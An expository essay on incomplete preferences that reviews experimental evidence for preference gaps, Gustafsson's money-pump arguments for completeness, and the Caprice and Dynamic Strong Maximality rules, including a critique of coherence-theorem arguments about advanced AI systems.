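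The rule gives no guidance to someone choosing a first job, who has no current option to keep. It predicts that people who do have one will stick with it. Karni and Vierø derive the consequences for an investor who divides money between assets. The more incomplete the investor's preferences are, the further prices can move before the investor has to respond, and the harder it is to predict which portfolio they will hold.

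### Why worst-case maximisation fills the gaps

Worst-case maximisation gives each option the lowest value that any function in the set assigns to it:

V(X) = the minimum of u(X) over all u in U.

In the jobs example, V(A) = 4, V(A+) = 4.4 and V(B) = 4, so the agent takes A+. Since V is a single number, it can rank any two options, and the ranking is complete and transitive. The gap between A and B has become a tie, and adding one unit of money to A is now enough to break it. The agent no longer behaves as if it had gaps at all. (The rule can even lose a strict preference, because two options with the same lowest value tie, although one may be better according to the other functions.)

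Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues apply the same idea to beliefs in their model of a policymaker. When she has to decide, she uses a complete relation that ranks options by their lowest expected utility over the set of probabilities.

The ranking depends on how we scale the utility functions, which the agent's preferences don't fix. Instead of the original values, we could use the amount of money, or the amount of leisure, that each function considers equal to the option:

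| Option | Lowest value on the original scale | Lowest worth in units of money | Lowest worth in units of leisure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 10 | 6.7 |
| A+ | 4.4 | 11 | 7.3 |
| B | 4 | 6.7 | 10 |

B ties with A on the original scale, comes last in money and first in leisure. The agent's preferences are the same in all three columns, so the choice of scale determines how the rule fills the gaps. E-admissibility avoids this problem because rescaling a function doesn't change which option it ranks highest, or which options come top in some mixture. Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, reach a similar conclusion about comparing people's well-being. They argue that any procedure that produces a complete ranking from incomplete preferences has to make a substantive normative choice.

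Worst-case maximisation also differs from Levi's E-admissibility rule by selecting Z, the only option that E-admissibility excludes. Z's lowest score is 4, while X and Y each have a lowest score of 0. If a worst-case agent can toss a coin to choose between X and Y, it prefers the toss, whose lowest score is 5.

The same happens in the jobs example. On the original scale, a toss between A+ and B is worth 5.2 at w = 0.4 and 5.3 at w = 0.6. The agent's own preferences don't rank this toss against A+ or B, but a worst-case agent prefers it to both. *Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2017) uses this combination of several utility functions and caution to explain why people might randomise on purpose. That makes it harder to interpret experiments in which subjects let a coin decide.

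### Looking for gaps in people's choices

We can learn little about someone's preferences from a single forced choice. Someone who takes B over A may prefer it, be indifferent, have made a mistake, or be unable to rank the two. Repeating the choice doesn't necessarily help. Cailloux and Destercke cite the psychologist Amos Tversky's observation that people who face the same choice repeatedly often change their answer, but they admit that complete preferences with occasional random fluctuations would look the same. They put more weight on systematic reversals, such as when people choose differently depending on whether the same outcomes are described as lives saved or as deaths.

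An arbitrary influence on choice can also be evidence that people lack a preference. Beresteanu and Rigotti study two 2018 elections to the Ohio Supreme Court, where the ballot didn't show the candidates' parties and the order of their names varied by precinct. They argue that the order shouldn't affect whom a voter prefers, so if it changes the vote shares, some voters had no preference for either candidate. In precinct data from Lorain County, ballot order had a noticeable but small effect on the estimates. More than 20% of those who turned out left these contests blank.

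This is reasonable evidence that some voters lacked a preference, but weaker evidence that their preferences were incomplete. Beresteanu and Rigotti assume, as is usual, that exact indifference has probability zero. But a voter who knew nothing about either candidate might well have been indifferent, and would also have been easily swayed by the candidates' order. The laboratory studies try to distinguish indifference from incomplete preferences by giving subjects something to do other than choose.

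### Paying to postpone a choice

In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) had subjects choose between lotteries and sure amounts of money, and let them postpone the decision to a later session at a small cost. Someone who is indifferent has no reason to pay for a delay, since either option would do. Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that preferences were significantly incomplete, and that subjects were still risk-averse when this incompleteness was taken into account. Karni and Vierø report that Danan and Ziegelmeyer measured incompleteness by dividing the range of sure amounts that a subject can't rank against a lottery by the difference between the lottery's two prizes.

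The cost of postponing rules out indifference fairly well, but not a wish for flexibility. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, point out that treating postponement as a sign of incomplete preferences depends on an assumed link between the two. A subject with complete preferences might also pay to wait if they thought their tastes could change before the next session. Feldman and Zhou (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Indecisiveness in Choice*, registered a related design in which subjects work through lists of choices between lotteries and may defer some of them. The design is meant to measure the whole range over which a person is unsure, and to test whether presenting the choices as gains or losses changes that range.

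### Leaving the choice to a coin

Cettolin and Riedl gave 55 participants a list of 21 choices between two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. Drawing a ball of the participant's chosen colour won €15. The first urn's composition was known and changed by five balls from one choice to the next, so its chance of winning fell from 100% to 0%. The second urn's composition was unknown and stayed the same throughout. Participants could choose either urn or a middle option, labelled as indifference, that left the decision to a fair random device.

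The list works like a series of sweetenings. If someone treats the unknown urn as equivalent to one particular chance of winning, at most one of the known urns can match it, so they should use the middle option at most once. This includes worst-case maximisers, who judge the unknown urn by its lowest chance of winning. Someone who can't rank the unknown urn against a 35%, 40% or 45% chance might use the middle option for all three.

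Of the participants analysed, 23% never used it, 29% used it once and 48% used it at least twice. Most of those who used it repeatedly did so in consecutive choices, as one would expect if there was a range of chances they couldn't rank against the unknown urn. The sample was small, with 35 participants left after Cettolin and Riedl excluded 20 who had made an obviously bad choice at one end of the list, such as turning down a certain win. Including those 20 gave similar results, but it is a little worrying that more than a third of the participants failed such an easy test.

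They then tested several other explanations:

- **Insensitivity to probability.** People might use the middle option repeatedly because a 40% chance and a 45% chance feel the same to them. Cettolin and Riedl estimated each participant's sensitivity from a separate set of 33 lotteries. Only 3 of the 17 who used the middle option repeatedly were insensitive enough for this to explain their choices.
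- **Mistakes, or ties that cover a range of similar options.** In a second experiment, 50 new participants chose between the known urns and a sure €7.50. If mistakes were responsible, the middle option should have been just as popular here. After similar exclusions, 90% used it at most once.
- **An accident of the prizes.** A third experiment, with 53 new participants, raised the prize for the unknown urn to €20. If people had a range of beliefs about that urn, they should now have trouble comparing it with higher known chances of winning. Use of the middle option did shift upwards, with significant increases at 55% and 60%. Participants also used it more often on average, 2.6 times instead of 2.1, but this difference wasn't significant.

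These tests make error an unlikely explanation, but some people may like the random device. The 2019 version of the study added an experiment to distinguish this taste from gaps in preferences. Anyone who prefers the device to either urn should be willing to pay a little to keep it, whereas someone who used it to avoid deciding may refuse. Among those who had used the device repeatedly, Cettolin and Riedl found that about half behaved as if they had gaps, about a third behaved as if they preferred to randomise, and the rest fitted both explanations. If half of all participants were repeat users, the clear evidence of gaps comes from roughly a quarter of participants, considerably fewer than the headline figure suggests.

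People also randomise deliberately in choices that don't involve urns of unknown composition. In an experiment that Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva published in 2017, subjects gave different answers to the same question even though they knew they would face it three times. *Ranges of Randomization* cites this experiment among several studies that found a preference for randomising in choices about lotteries, delayed payments and money for others. It argues that this preference is widespread and that people don't only randomise between options they value almost equally.

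People may like randomising because their preferences are incomplete. Qiu (2019), in *Indecisiveness*, models people who have incomplete preferences and try to complete them, and reports an experiment that supports the model. If people do this cautiously, like the agent in Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' model, they may be willing to pay for the coin. The payment test shows whether a person values randomising, but not why, so some of the third of repeat users that Cettolin and Riedl attribute to a taste for randomising could have incomplete preferences.

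### Letting people say that they don't know

Nielsen and Rigotti asked people directly how they ranked gambles on the dictionary's word of the day. The 639 participants in their main online sample made 50 comparisons. In each, they could rank the first gamble higher, rank the second higher, rank the two exactly the same, or answer that they didn't know.

To give people a reason to answer honestly, Nielsen and Rigotti used an algorithm that predicted from each person's rankings which of two other gambles they would prefer, and paid them that one. The algorithm ignored the questions people said they couldn't answer, so participants had a reason to give a ranking when they had one and to say they didn't know when they didn't. Paying people according to their choices would have required the experimenters to pick a gamble whenever someone said they didn't know, and some people might give that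 answer because they like surprises. The incentive is imperfect because most participants knew little about how the algorithm worked. However, two very different algorithms produced similar answers.

Several checks suggest that people distinguished gaps from ties. When people compared a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. In the main sample, people tended to report ties between gambles with similar payoffs and gaps between gambles with very different ones. They took an average of 10.5 seconds to report a gap, 9.7 to report a tie and 8.8 to report a strict preference, although these differences weren't significant at the 5% level.

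A further 200 participants compared gambles with some of the payoffs hidden. When both gambles had the same hidden payoff, almost everyone worked out that the hidden payoff didn't matter. When the hidden payoffs differed, 36% said they didn't know which gamble they preferred, and about half said so when working out the payoffs required complicated arithmetic. This shows that people will say they don't know when they are stuck. But being stuck on arithmetic may not be a gap in their preferences, since they haven't yet managed to compare the options.

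It is important to let subjects report ties, because ties seem to be common. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, showed 138 laboratory subjects 50 menus of consumer goods and let them choose more than one item from each. Most came close to maximising a single utility function, with at least one real tie and typically more than three. Such designs could also use property beta to detect gaps in preferences. Someone who is indifferent between two goods should drop both when a better version of one appears, whereas someone with a gap between them may still choose the good that was not improved.

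Nielsen and Rigotti's participants also made the same 50 comparisons without the option to report a tie or a gap. They violated transitivity far more often in this forced version, and the ties and gaps they had reported in the unforced version could explain about a third of the violations. Similarly, in experiments with real goods, people who could defer a choice at a small cost were generally more consistent in the choices they did make than people who had to choose every time.

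When participants had reported a strict preference in the unforced version, they reversed it in the forced version 14% of the time. Nielsen and Rigotti interpret these reversals as gaps in their preferences that people may not know they have. On that interpretation, 95% of participants had at least one hidden gap, and 2% had neither a hidden gap nor a reported one.

The 95% figure is much weaker evidence than the 39% who reported a gap directly. A typical participant stated about 45 strict preferences. If everyone had complete preferences, but each stated preference had an independent 14% chance of being reversed by random error, only about one person in a thousand would have no reversals. Nielsen and Rigotti also found that reversals were most common on the questions where other people said they didn't know. That fits their interpretation, but people also make more mistakes when two options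 are close in value, so random error could produce the same pattern.

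## The money-pump argument for complete preferences

Even if gaps in people's preferences are common, they could still be a mistake that leaves people worse off. Writers on AI safety have often argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility because they won't pursue dominated strategies. This argument relies on "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that an agent will be liable to pursue such strategies unless it maximises expected utility. But none of the theorems usually cited proves this. The money-pump argument for completeness does connect preference gaps with losses, but it relies on assumptions about rational choice that one can reasonably reject.

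### What the theorems prove

| Result | Starting point | Conclusion | Does it mention dominated strategies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| von Neumann–Morgenstern | preferences over lotteries with known probabilities | the preferences satisfy the four axioms exactly when the agent maximises expected utility | no |
| Savage | preferences over options whose probabilities are not given | an agent that satisfies the axioms maximises expected utility, with probabilities derived from its preferences | no |
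| Bolker–Jeffrey | preferences over propositions | an agent that satisfies the axioms maximises a form of expected utility | no |
| Dutch book arguments | an agent's degrees of belief and the bets it accepts because of them | an agent can be led into a sure loss if its beliefs violate the probability axioms or it updates them in the wrong way | yes, but only for beliefs |
| Cox | degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms | they have the structure of probabilities | no |
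| Complete class theorem | complete and transitive preferences over the outcomes in each possible state of the world | a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that give every state a positive chance | yes |

The first three results assume completeness as an axiom, so they can't give a reason to accept it. Dutch book arguments show that an agent with incoherent probabilities can be made to lose money. For example, someone who gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.6 will pay 60 cents for each of two bets, exactly one of which will pay a dollar, and will lose 20 cents whatever the weather. These arguments don't support completeness either, because an agent can have coherent probabilities and still be unable to rank an egg against a wedding album.

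The complete class theorem comes closest to what the argument needs. Suppose a firm has to choose a policy before it knows whether demand will be high or low. Policy P earns 3 if demand is high and 1 if it is low, Q earns 1 and 3, and R earns 1 and 0. P dominates R, so no probabilities make R the best policy. P is best if high demand is likely enough, and Q is best if low demand is. The theorem generalises this link between being undominated and being best under some probabilities. But it assumes that each policy already has a single number in each state. If a policy's result were the egg in one state and the album in the other, there would be no numbers to average until someone had ranked the two.

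Some defenders of the theorem reply that decision theory is about an agent's behaviour, not what goes on inside it. If an agent has gaps in its preferences but remembers what it has turned down and never accepts anything worse, it may seem to an observer to place equal value on the options it chose between arbitrarily. That may well be true over a single series of choices, especially once the agent has turned down a wide range of options. But it doesn't help the theorem, which assumes a complete ranking and so can't establish that agents will have one. Behaviour on separate occasions can also reveal a gap, as with the undominated choices from {A, B}, {A+, B} and {A, A+} that no complete and transitive ranking permits.

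The claim about AI systems seems to go back to Steve Omohundro's 2007 paper on self-improving AI. Omohundro tried to derive expected utility from the requirement that an agent have no vulnerabilities, rather than assuming its axioms. He argued against cyclic preferences and concluded that the agent must have a complete ranking. But the agent in the standing example has no cyclic preferences and can't rank B against the three versions of A. Omohundro also ignored continuity. He presented his treatment of gambles as a simpler variant of a 1987 argument by the economist Jerry Green. But Green had assumed all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms except independence, and he claimed only qualified support for independence.

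### The single-souring pump

Gustafsson's case for completeness in *Money-Pump Arguments* begins with a pump that he credits to Ruth Chang. An agent with the standing preferences owns A, the egg, and knows that it will receive at most two offers:

```
node 1 -- keep --> A
   |
  swap
   |
node 2 -- keep --> B
   |
  swap
   |
   A−
```

At node 1 the agent can keep the egg (A) or swap it for the album. It has a preferential gap between the two, so neither choice goes against its preferences. If it swaps, it reaches node 2, where it can keep the album or swap it for the egg minus a dollar (A−). It has a preferential gap between these too. An agent that swaps both times ends up with A−, although it could have kept A by refusing the first offer.

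An agent with transitive preferences that is indifferent between A and B is safe. It ranks B as high as A and prefers A to A−, so it also prefers B to A− and keeps the album at node 2. The first swap is harmless because the agent values the album as much as the egg. This reasoning doesn't apply to an agent with a gap between A and B, because that agent doesn't rank B at least as high as A.

Each swap between the jobs can seem reasonable at some weight. At w = 0.4, swapping A for B raises the value of the agent's job from 4 to 6. At w = 0.6, swapping B for A− raises it from 4 to 5.4. No single weight makes both swaps improvements, and A− is worth less than A at every weight.

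Backward induction doesn't solve the problem by itself. The candidate in the story about the dean could predict her choice at the last node because she preferred one of the two options there. An agent with a preference gap at node 2 can't predict its choice this way, so it is unclear which outcomes the agent is choosing between at node 1.

### The single-sweetening pump

If the last option is A+ instead of A−, the agent can lose out by refusing to swap. It owns A, can exchange it for B, and can then exchange B for A+. An agent that follows the veto rule refuses B because it can't rank B against A, so it finishes with A when it could have had A+.

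Looking ahead doesn't help this agent. It knows that if it had B it would keep it, since it can't rank B against A+ either. As far as it can tell, then, the first swap leads only to B. An agent indifferent between A and B would prefer A+ to B by transitivity, so it would know that the first swap leads to A+ and would accept it.

Simple rules therefore don't protect an agent from both pumps. If it refuses every swap between options it can't rank, it avoids losing a dollar in the souring pump but misses the chance to gain one in the sweetening pump. If it accepts every such swap, it gets A+ in the sweetening pump but A− in the souring pump.

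Only the souring pump leaves an exploiter with any money, and Gustafsson builds his argument on it.

### Why a possible loss isn't enough

The single-souring pump is non-forcing, so the exploiter may end up only trading an album for an egg. Gustafsson accepts that this makes the pump a poor way to extract money.

It also leaves a hole in the argument. Gustafsson assumes that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free, which he calls the Principle of Unexploitability. He also assumes that there is no rational luck. If some possible situation would force an agent with certain preferences to violate a requirement of rationality, those preferences are irrational even for an agent that will never be in that situation. So one can't defend gaps by saying that money pumps are rare. But this second principle applies only if the agent's preferences *force* the violation,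 and an agent in the single-souring pump is free to avoid it.

In a version due to Peter Hammond, the agent risks a loss on either of two branches. Let B− be the album with a dollar to pay. The agent first chooses a branch, and the first branch offers A− or B while the second offers A or B−. If it ends with A−, it could have had A on the other branch, and if it ends with B−, it could have had B. But it can still choose B on the first branch or A on the second and lose nothing, so this pump is non-forcing too.

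Gustafsson answers in two stages. He first argues that an agent with gaps must refuse the first swap in the single-souring pump, and then constructs another pump that takes advantage of this caution. The first stage has four premises:

- **The Irrationality of Single Sourings.** If an agent knows its decision tree, it is irrational to turn down an option and then choose a soured version of it at the next node.
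- **Rational Decomposition.** If a sequence of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
- **Decision-Tree Separability.** Whether an option is rational at a node depends only on the parts of the tree that the agent can still reach from there.
- **Future-Choice Independence.** Whether an option is rational at a node doesn't depend on what the agent will in fact choose later.

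The reasoning then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that an agent with a gap between A and B swaps twice and ends up with A−. By the first premise, this sequence is irrational.
2. Suppose also, for the sake of argument, that its preferences are rational. By decomposition, at least one of the two swaps is irrational.
3. The second swap can't be the irrational one. The only options left at node 2 are B and A−, and the agent prefers neither. By separability, it makes no difference that A was once available.
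4. So the first swap is irrational if the agent goes on to make the second.
5. By Future-Choice Independence, the first swap is irrational whatever the agent does next.

Gustafsson calls the resulting rule Minimal Unidimensional Precaution. Under this rule, you should keep X if the alternative is to move on to a choice between a soured version of X and something you don't prefer to that soured version.

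He also gives a more direct argument, which he considers slightly less conclusive. If the agent goes on to node 2, it can't get anything it prefers to A, and it might choose A−, which it likes less than A. He generalises this into precautionary backward induction, which forbids an option that could turn out worse than the alternative but couldn't turn out better. In the sweetening pump, the same rule tells the agent to give up A if it might choose A+ at the next node, because keeping A could then turn out worse than giving it up but couldn't turn out better.

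### Are sequences irrational only when a choice is?

Gustafsson defends Rational Decomposition by pointing out that agents make their choices one at a time. If a sequence of choices is irrational but no single choice in it is, the prohibition on the sequence never requires the agent to choose differently.

The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz suggests a counterexample in which an agent is undecided between two complete rankings, one with B above A and A−, and the other with B below both. Swapping A for B is reasonable on the first ranking, and swapping B for A− is reasonable on the second. Each swap therefore seems permissible, but making both is irrational because both rankings put A− below A. Gustafsson objects that this agent looks only one step ahead. In Rabinowicz's amended version, the agent strongly but falsely believes that it will choose B. Gustafsson answers that a ban on the sequence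 would still give the agent no guidance at any particular moment.

Such a ban could guide the agent by forbidding the last step, so that an agent that had given up A would have to refuse A− at node 2. Gustafsson notes that this is compatible with decomposition, because it makes one of the choices irrational. But it violates separability, because it makes an option at node 2 irrational because of something the agent can no longer have. His argument against Rabinowicz therefore depends mainly on separability.

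Future-Choice Independence is also open to question. In 2016 Gustafsson himself argued that giving up A is irrational if the agent later chooses A−, but permissible if it later chooses B. He now rejects this view because he thinks the rationality of a choice may depend on what the agent *expects* to do later, but not on what it will actually do.

### The Precaution Money Pump

The second stage needs a slightly worse, or "soured", version of each option that still can't be ranked against the other option. Gustafsson's definition of a gap guarantees such a version for at least one of the two options. He adds a premise, Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity, that if one option can be soured without becoming rankable against the other, then so can the other. He reasons that whatever makes two options hard to compare should affect them both.

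This premise is fairly modest. Suppose an agent has a preferential gap between A and B, and its preferences have a multi-utility representation. Then at least one of the utility functions ranks B above A, and worsening B by less than its lead on that function preserves the gap. So the premise holds whenever small enough sourings are available. If an option comes in indivisible units, Gustafsson suggests souring it by introducing a small probability of getting the worse version.

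Now let A−− be the egg minus two dollars. The agent owns A, can't rank any version of the egg against any version of the album, and knows the following tree:

```
node 1 -- accept --> A−
   |
 refuse
   |
node 2 -- accept --> A−−
   |
 refuse
   |
node 3 -- accept --> B
   |
 refuse
   |
node 4 -- accept --> B−
   |
 refuse
   |
   A
```

Working backwards with the precautionary rule gives the following choices:

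| Node | Accepting gives | Refusing could lead to | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | B− | A | either, because of the gap |
| 3 | B | A or B− | accepts, because B− is worse than B and A is no better |
| 2 | A−− | B | either, because of the gap |
| 1 | A− | A−− or B | accepts, because A−− is worse than A− and B is no better |

The agent therefore pays a dollar at node 1, although it could have kept the egg for free by refusing every offer. This pump is forcing, since the rule requires the agent to accept. Gustafsson concludes that the gap itself is irrational, on the principle that rational preferences can't force an agent into irrationality. The conclusion also requires that such a series of offers be possible, though it need not be likely.

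An agent indifferent between A and B would end up with one of them without paying. At node 4 it would keep A, which it prefers to B−. Refusing at node 2 would therefore lead to A or B, both of which it prefers to A−−, and refusing at node 1 would lead to something it prefers to A−.

Backward induction raises a difficulty here. It asks what the agent would do at nodes 2, 3 and 4, but the agent can reach those nodes only by refusing at node 1, which turns out to be irrational. Why assume that an agent that has just chosen irrationally will choose rationally from then on? Gustafsson assumes only that the agent stays rational, and trusts itself to, at nodes it can reach without an irrational choice. He then rules out the possibilities in turn:

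1. Suppose it could reach all of nodes 2, 3 and 4 this way. Then the reasoning in the table applies, refusing at node 3 is irrational, and it can't reach node 4 this way after all.
2. Suppose it could reach nodes 2 and 3. It would then accept B at node 3, so refusing at node 1 would risk A−− for no possible improvement on A−. Refusing at node 1 would be irrational, and it couldn't reach node 2.
3. Suppose it could reach only node 2. It would then be irrational to refuse there, so the agent would accept A−−. But it prefers the A− on offer at node 1, so it would be irrational to go on to node 2.

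On every supposition, refusing the first offer is irrational.

The loss can also be much larger than a dollar. If the gaps remain when the options differ slightly in money, Gustafsson can add a choice before a long series of such pumps, and the agent will pay a large sum to avoid them.

### Paying for protection against oneself

The agent in this pump could refuse all four offers without acting against any of its preferences. At each node, refusing leaves it on course for A, and it never prefers what it is offered to A. The candidate with cyclic preferences, by contrast, could keep her professorship only by turning down a job she preferred to it. The agent with incomplete preferences pays because it is cautious about what it might do at later nodes.

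That caution seems misplaced if the agent knows what it will do. Suppose it always keeps what it has when it lacks a preference between two options, and is certain it would refuse to trade at every later node. It would then pay a dollar to protect itself from choices it knows it won't make.

Gustafsson discusses the same worry about the single-souring pump, for an agent that is certain a tie-breaking rule will lead it to B at node 2. He answers that he derives the precautionary rule without mentioning the agent's expectations, so the premises are no less plausible when the agent is certain. He suspects that people who find the result puzzling are thinking that an agent certain to follow a tie-breaking rule would be irrational to depart from it. If that were true, choosing A− at node 2 could be irrational and the derivation would fail, but that view would violate separability.

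This answer is valid but not very reassuring. Although the premises don't mention expectations, an agent that pays to prevent something it is certain won't happen looks more like a counterexample to the premises than a consequence of them. The more direct argument for precaution is weaker, because it requires the agent to treat every choice that isn't irrational as one it might make, and an agent that is certain of its later choices has no reason to do that.

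### Do forgone options matter?

Gustafsson accepts Decision-Tree Separability mainly because he regards a forgone option as a sunk cost. By node 2 of the single-souring pump, the agent has given up the egg and can now have only the album or the egg minus a dollar, so he thinks only its preference between those two should guide its choice.

He supports this by asking which choice the agent would regret if it ended up with A−. At node 1 the agent turned down the egg, which it preferred to A−, so it should regret the first swap. It shouldn't regret swapping again at node 2, because it didn't prefer the album it gave up there to A−.

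He also considers an agent that reasons forwards, assuming that its earlier choices were rational. If it was rational to give up the egg, the agent can't now choose the egg minus a dollar, because the two choices together would be irrational. So it must keep the album. Gustafsson objects that an agent making its last choice has no reason to care whether an earlier choice was rational. Assuming that other players have been rational can help you predict what they will do next, but there are no choices after node 2 to predict.

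The economist Mark Machina denies that paying attention to the past in this way is a sunk-cost fallacy. Gustafsson thinks Machina shows only that an agent's earlier choices can affect how much it values its present options, not that the options it turned down can affect this.

*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that an agent able to see the whole tree has no reason to treat each choice as though it were its last. This is a fair criticism of the story about the dean, and Gustafsson rejects that version for the same reason. The criticism needs some care when applied to separability, because that principle allows an agent to remember that it gave up the egg and to use that memory in predicting its own behaviour. Separability rules out that giving up the egg could make it irrational to take A− now.

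One could also try to avoid separability by describing the outcomes in more detail. Perhaps the agent can't rank the album against the egg minus a dollar, but prefers the album to the more specific outcome of having the egg minus a dollar when it could have kept the egg. Then there would be no gap at node 2, and the agent would keep the album. Gustafsson replies that if we could distinguish outcomes as finely as we liked, we could explain away any apparent violation of any requirement. He treats two outcomes as the same if a rational agent must be indifferent between them, and he argues that a rational agent must be indifferent to whether it could have had the egg for free. This constraint is sensible, but it can't independently support separability, because whether a rational agent may care about what it could have had is very close to the question in dispute.

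*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports Thornley's point that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid the money pump by never accepting an option less preferred than one they turned down, a policy Petersen has developed into a formal rule. The paper argues that this work gives strong reason to doubt separability, and therefore to doubt that rationality requires the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Gustafsson can answer that a policy's usefulness doesn't show that departing from it is irrational. An agent that had such a policy and took A− at node 2 anyway would still be choosing between two options without preferring either.

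The sunk-cost argument is much more convincing when an agent's preferences are complete than when they are incomplete. Someone who sits through a bad film because the ticket was expensive is acting against their present preference for leaving. An agent that keeps the album because it has already turned down the egg isn't acting against any preference, because it has none between the album and A−. It uses its memory of the egg to make a choice that its preferences leave open, and the usual complaint about sunk costs doesn't count against using the past in this way.

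Gustafsson wants to show that rationality forbids gaps in preferences, so he needs separability as a claim about which choices are rational. Someone predicting how an advanced AI system will behave has to show instead that the system won't in fact take forgone options into account. A designer could build a system that does, and it would avoid the loss whether or not separability is true. So even a fully successful argument about rationality would not support the prediction.

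### Why the other pumps depend on this one

Gustafsson argues for the axioms in a fixed order. His argument for completeness doesn't assume any of the others. His argument for transitivity assumes completeness, his argument for independence assumes both, and his argument for continuity assumes all three. (He describes the last as only almost a money-pump argument.)

The money-pump argument for transitivity shows why completeness has to be established first. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but is indifferent between X and Z. Let X− be a slightly worse version of X that the agent still prefers to Y. Because the agent is indifferent between X and Z, it prefers Z to any worse version of X, including X−. It therefore prefers X− to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X−, which is a cycle that the Upfront Money Pump can exploit.

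If there is a gap between X and Z instead, souring X to X− may leave Z and X− unranked. There is then no cycle, so the pump doesn't work. Gustafsson doesn't need a separate pump for this case, because he has already ruled out gaps.

A simpler way to try to exploit the agent is to let it choose between X and Z and, if it takes Z, offer it Y for a penny and then X for another penny. An agent that looks only one step ahead could end up with X minus two cents, but one that looks further ahead will see that buying Y leads to this outcome, which it need not prefer to Z. It can take X at the start, or take Z and keep it. Nothing forces it to pay, so this scheme has the same weakness as the single-souring pump. Gustafsson, in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, likewise concluded that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rational agents may have incomplete preferences.

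The argument against cyclic preferences doesn't assume completeness, because every step in the Upfront Money Pump follows from a strict preference. It does assume separability, so someone who rejects that principle entirely would have to give up this argument too. A critic of the argument for completeness could instead accept that forgone options never justify acting against a present preference, and hold only that an agent may use them to choose between options it can't rank. The candidate who prefers Z to X at the last node would still have to take Z, but the agent at node 2 could keep its album.

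## Planning rules that avoid dominated outcomes

When an agent can't rank some options and chooses between them based on what it has already given up, its choices depend on its history as well as its preferences. The economist Michael Mandler defends this kind of choice. His *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (2005) linked incomplete preferences to sequences of choices that are intransitive but rational. In *The Rationality of Choice* (2025), he argues that an agent can always violate completeness or transitivity without making decisions that leave it worse off. It can avoid such decisions by keeping what it has until someone offers it an unambiguous improvement.

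In the money–leisure example, an agent like this turns down B if it has job A, and turns down A+ if it has job B. But if it has A, it accepts A+. An observer who took each choice to reveal a preference would conclude that the agent prefers A to B, B to A+, and A+ to A, which is a cycle. Nobody can use this cycle to extract money, because the agent only moves to something it prefers. By transitivity, it prefers whatever it ends up with to everything it had before.

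In the single-sweetening pump, this agent refuses B and so misses A+, a sure gain. Mandler's claim still holds if "worse off" means worse off than before.

### Remembering what one has turned down

Thornley proposes a policy that lets the agent trade away what it already has. If the agent has turned down an option X, it won't later choose anything it likes strictly less than X. In the single-souring pump, the agent can swap the egg for the album, but it can't then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, because it likes that less than the egg it turned down.

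A policy like this would be unattractive if it sometimes made the agent act against its preferences. Thornley proves that it never does, given three assumptions:

- The agent's strict preferences are transitive.
- The agent knows in advance which trades it will be offered.
- The agent can use backward induction, so it takes its later choices into account when making earlier ones.

Suppose the agent can keep X at node 1 or go on to node 2, where it must choose between Y and Z. The proof is by contradiction:

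1. The agent goes on to node 2. Since it knew what was there, at least one of Y and Z is not worse than X in its eyes. Otherwise it would have kept X.
2. Suppose the policy now makes it act against a preference. Then the policy must rule out one option, say Y, because the agent prefers X to Y, and leave it with Z, although it prefers Y to Z.
3. By transitivity, the agent also prefers X to Z. Both options at node 2 are then worse than X, which contradicts step 1.

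The argument extends to longer menus. If the policy allows one option at node 2 and the agent prefers a second option there, the policy allows the second too, because if X were better than the second option, it would also be better than the first. The agent can therefore keep moving to options it prefers until it reaches one that the policy allows and to which it prefers nothing else on the menu.

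The second and third assumptions support step 1. An agent that couldn't see ahead might give up X and find that every option at node 2 is worse than X. The policy would then rule out every option, and the agent would have to violate the policy. Thornley doesn't count this against the agent's preferences, since ignorance or poor reasoning would explain the loss.

### The Caprice Rule

Thornley's policy depends only on what the agent has already turned down, so it doesn't help in the sweetening pump, where the agent hasn't yet turned down anything better when it decides to keep A. He therefore proposes a more general rule, which he calls Caprice after a similar rule by the philosopher Brian Weatherson for agents with several probability functions. The agent compares whole sequences of trades by their results. It rules out a sequence if another available sequence has a result that is at least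 as good on every utility function in the agent's set and better on at least one. It then picks arbitrarily from the sequences that remain.

With the values from the money–leisure example, the rule gives the following verdicts:

| Pump | Sequence | Result | Value at w = 0.4 | Value at w = 0.6 | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souring | keep A | A | 4 | 6 | yes |
| Souring | swap once | B | 6 | 4 | yes |
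| Souring | swap twice | A− | 3.6 | 5.4 | no, because A is better |
| Sweetening | keep A | A | 4 | 6 | no, because A+ is better |
| Sweetening | swap once | B | 6 | 4 | yes |
| Sweetening | swap twice | A+ | 4.4 | 6.6 | yes |

The agent must make the first swap in the sweetening pump, although it can't rank B against A. It may then stop at B or go on to A+. In the souring pump, it may accept or refuse the first swap, but it must not make both swaps. In both cases, the agent still can't rank A and B.

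The Caprice Rule also defeats the Precaution Money Pump, in which Gustafsson's cautious agent pays a dollar at the first node. The pump can end in A−, A−−, B, B− or A, and the rule allows only A and B. The agent therefore refuses the first two offers. At node 3 it may take B, but if it refuses, it must also refuse B− at node 4, because it could have had B. The cautious agent pays because it might make a bad choice later, and the rule forbids those choices.

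### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Petersen's rule applies the same idea at each node, so the agent can reconsider as it goes. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* calls it Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM). A plan is permissible at a node if and only if:

- (a) it is strongly maximal among the plans available at that node, and
- (b) no other such plan was more choiceworthy at an earlier node.

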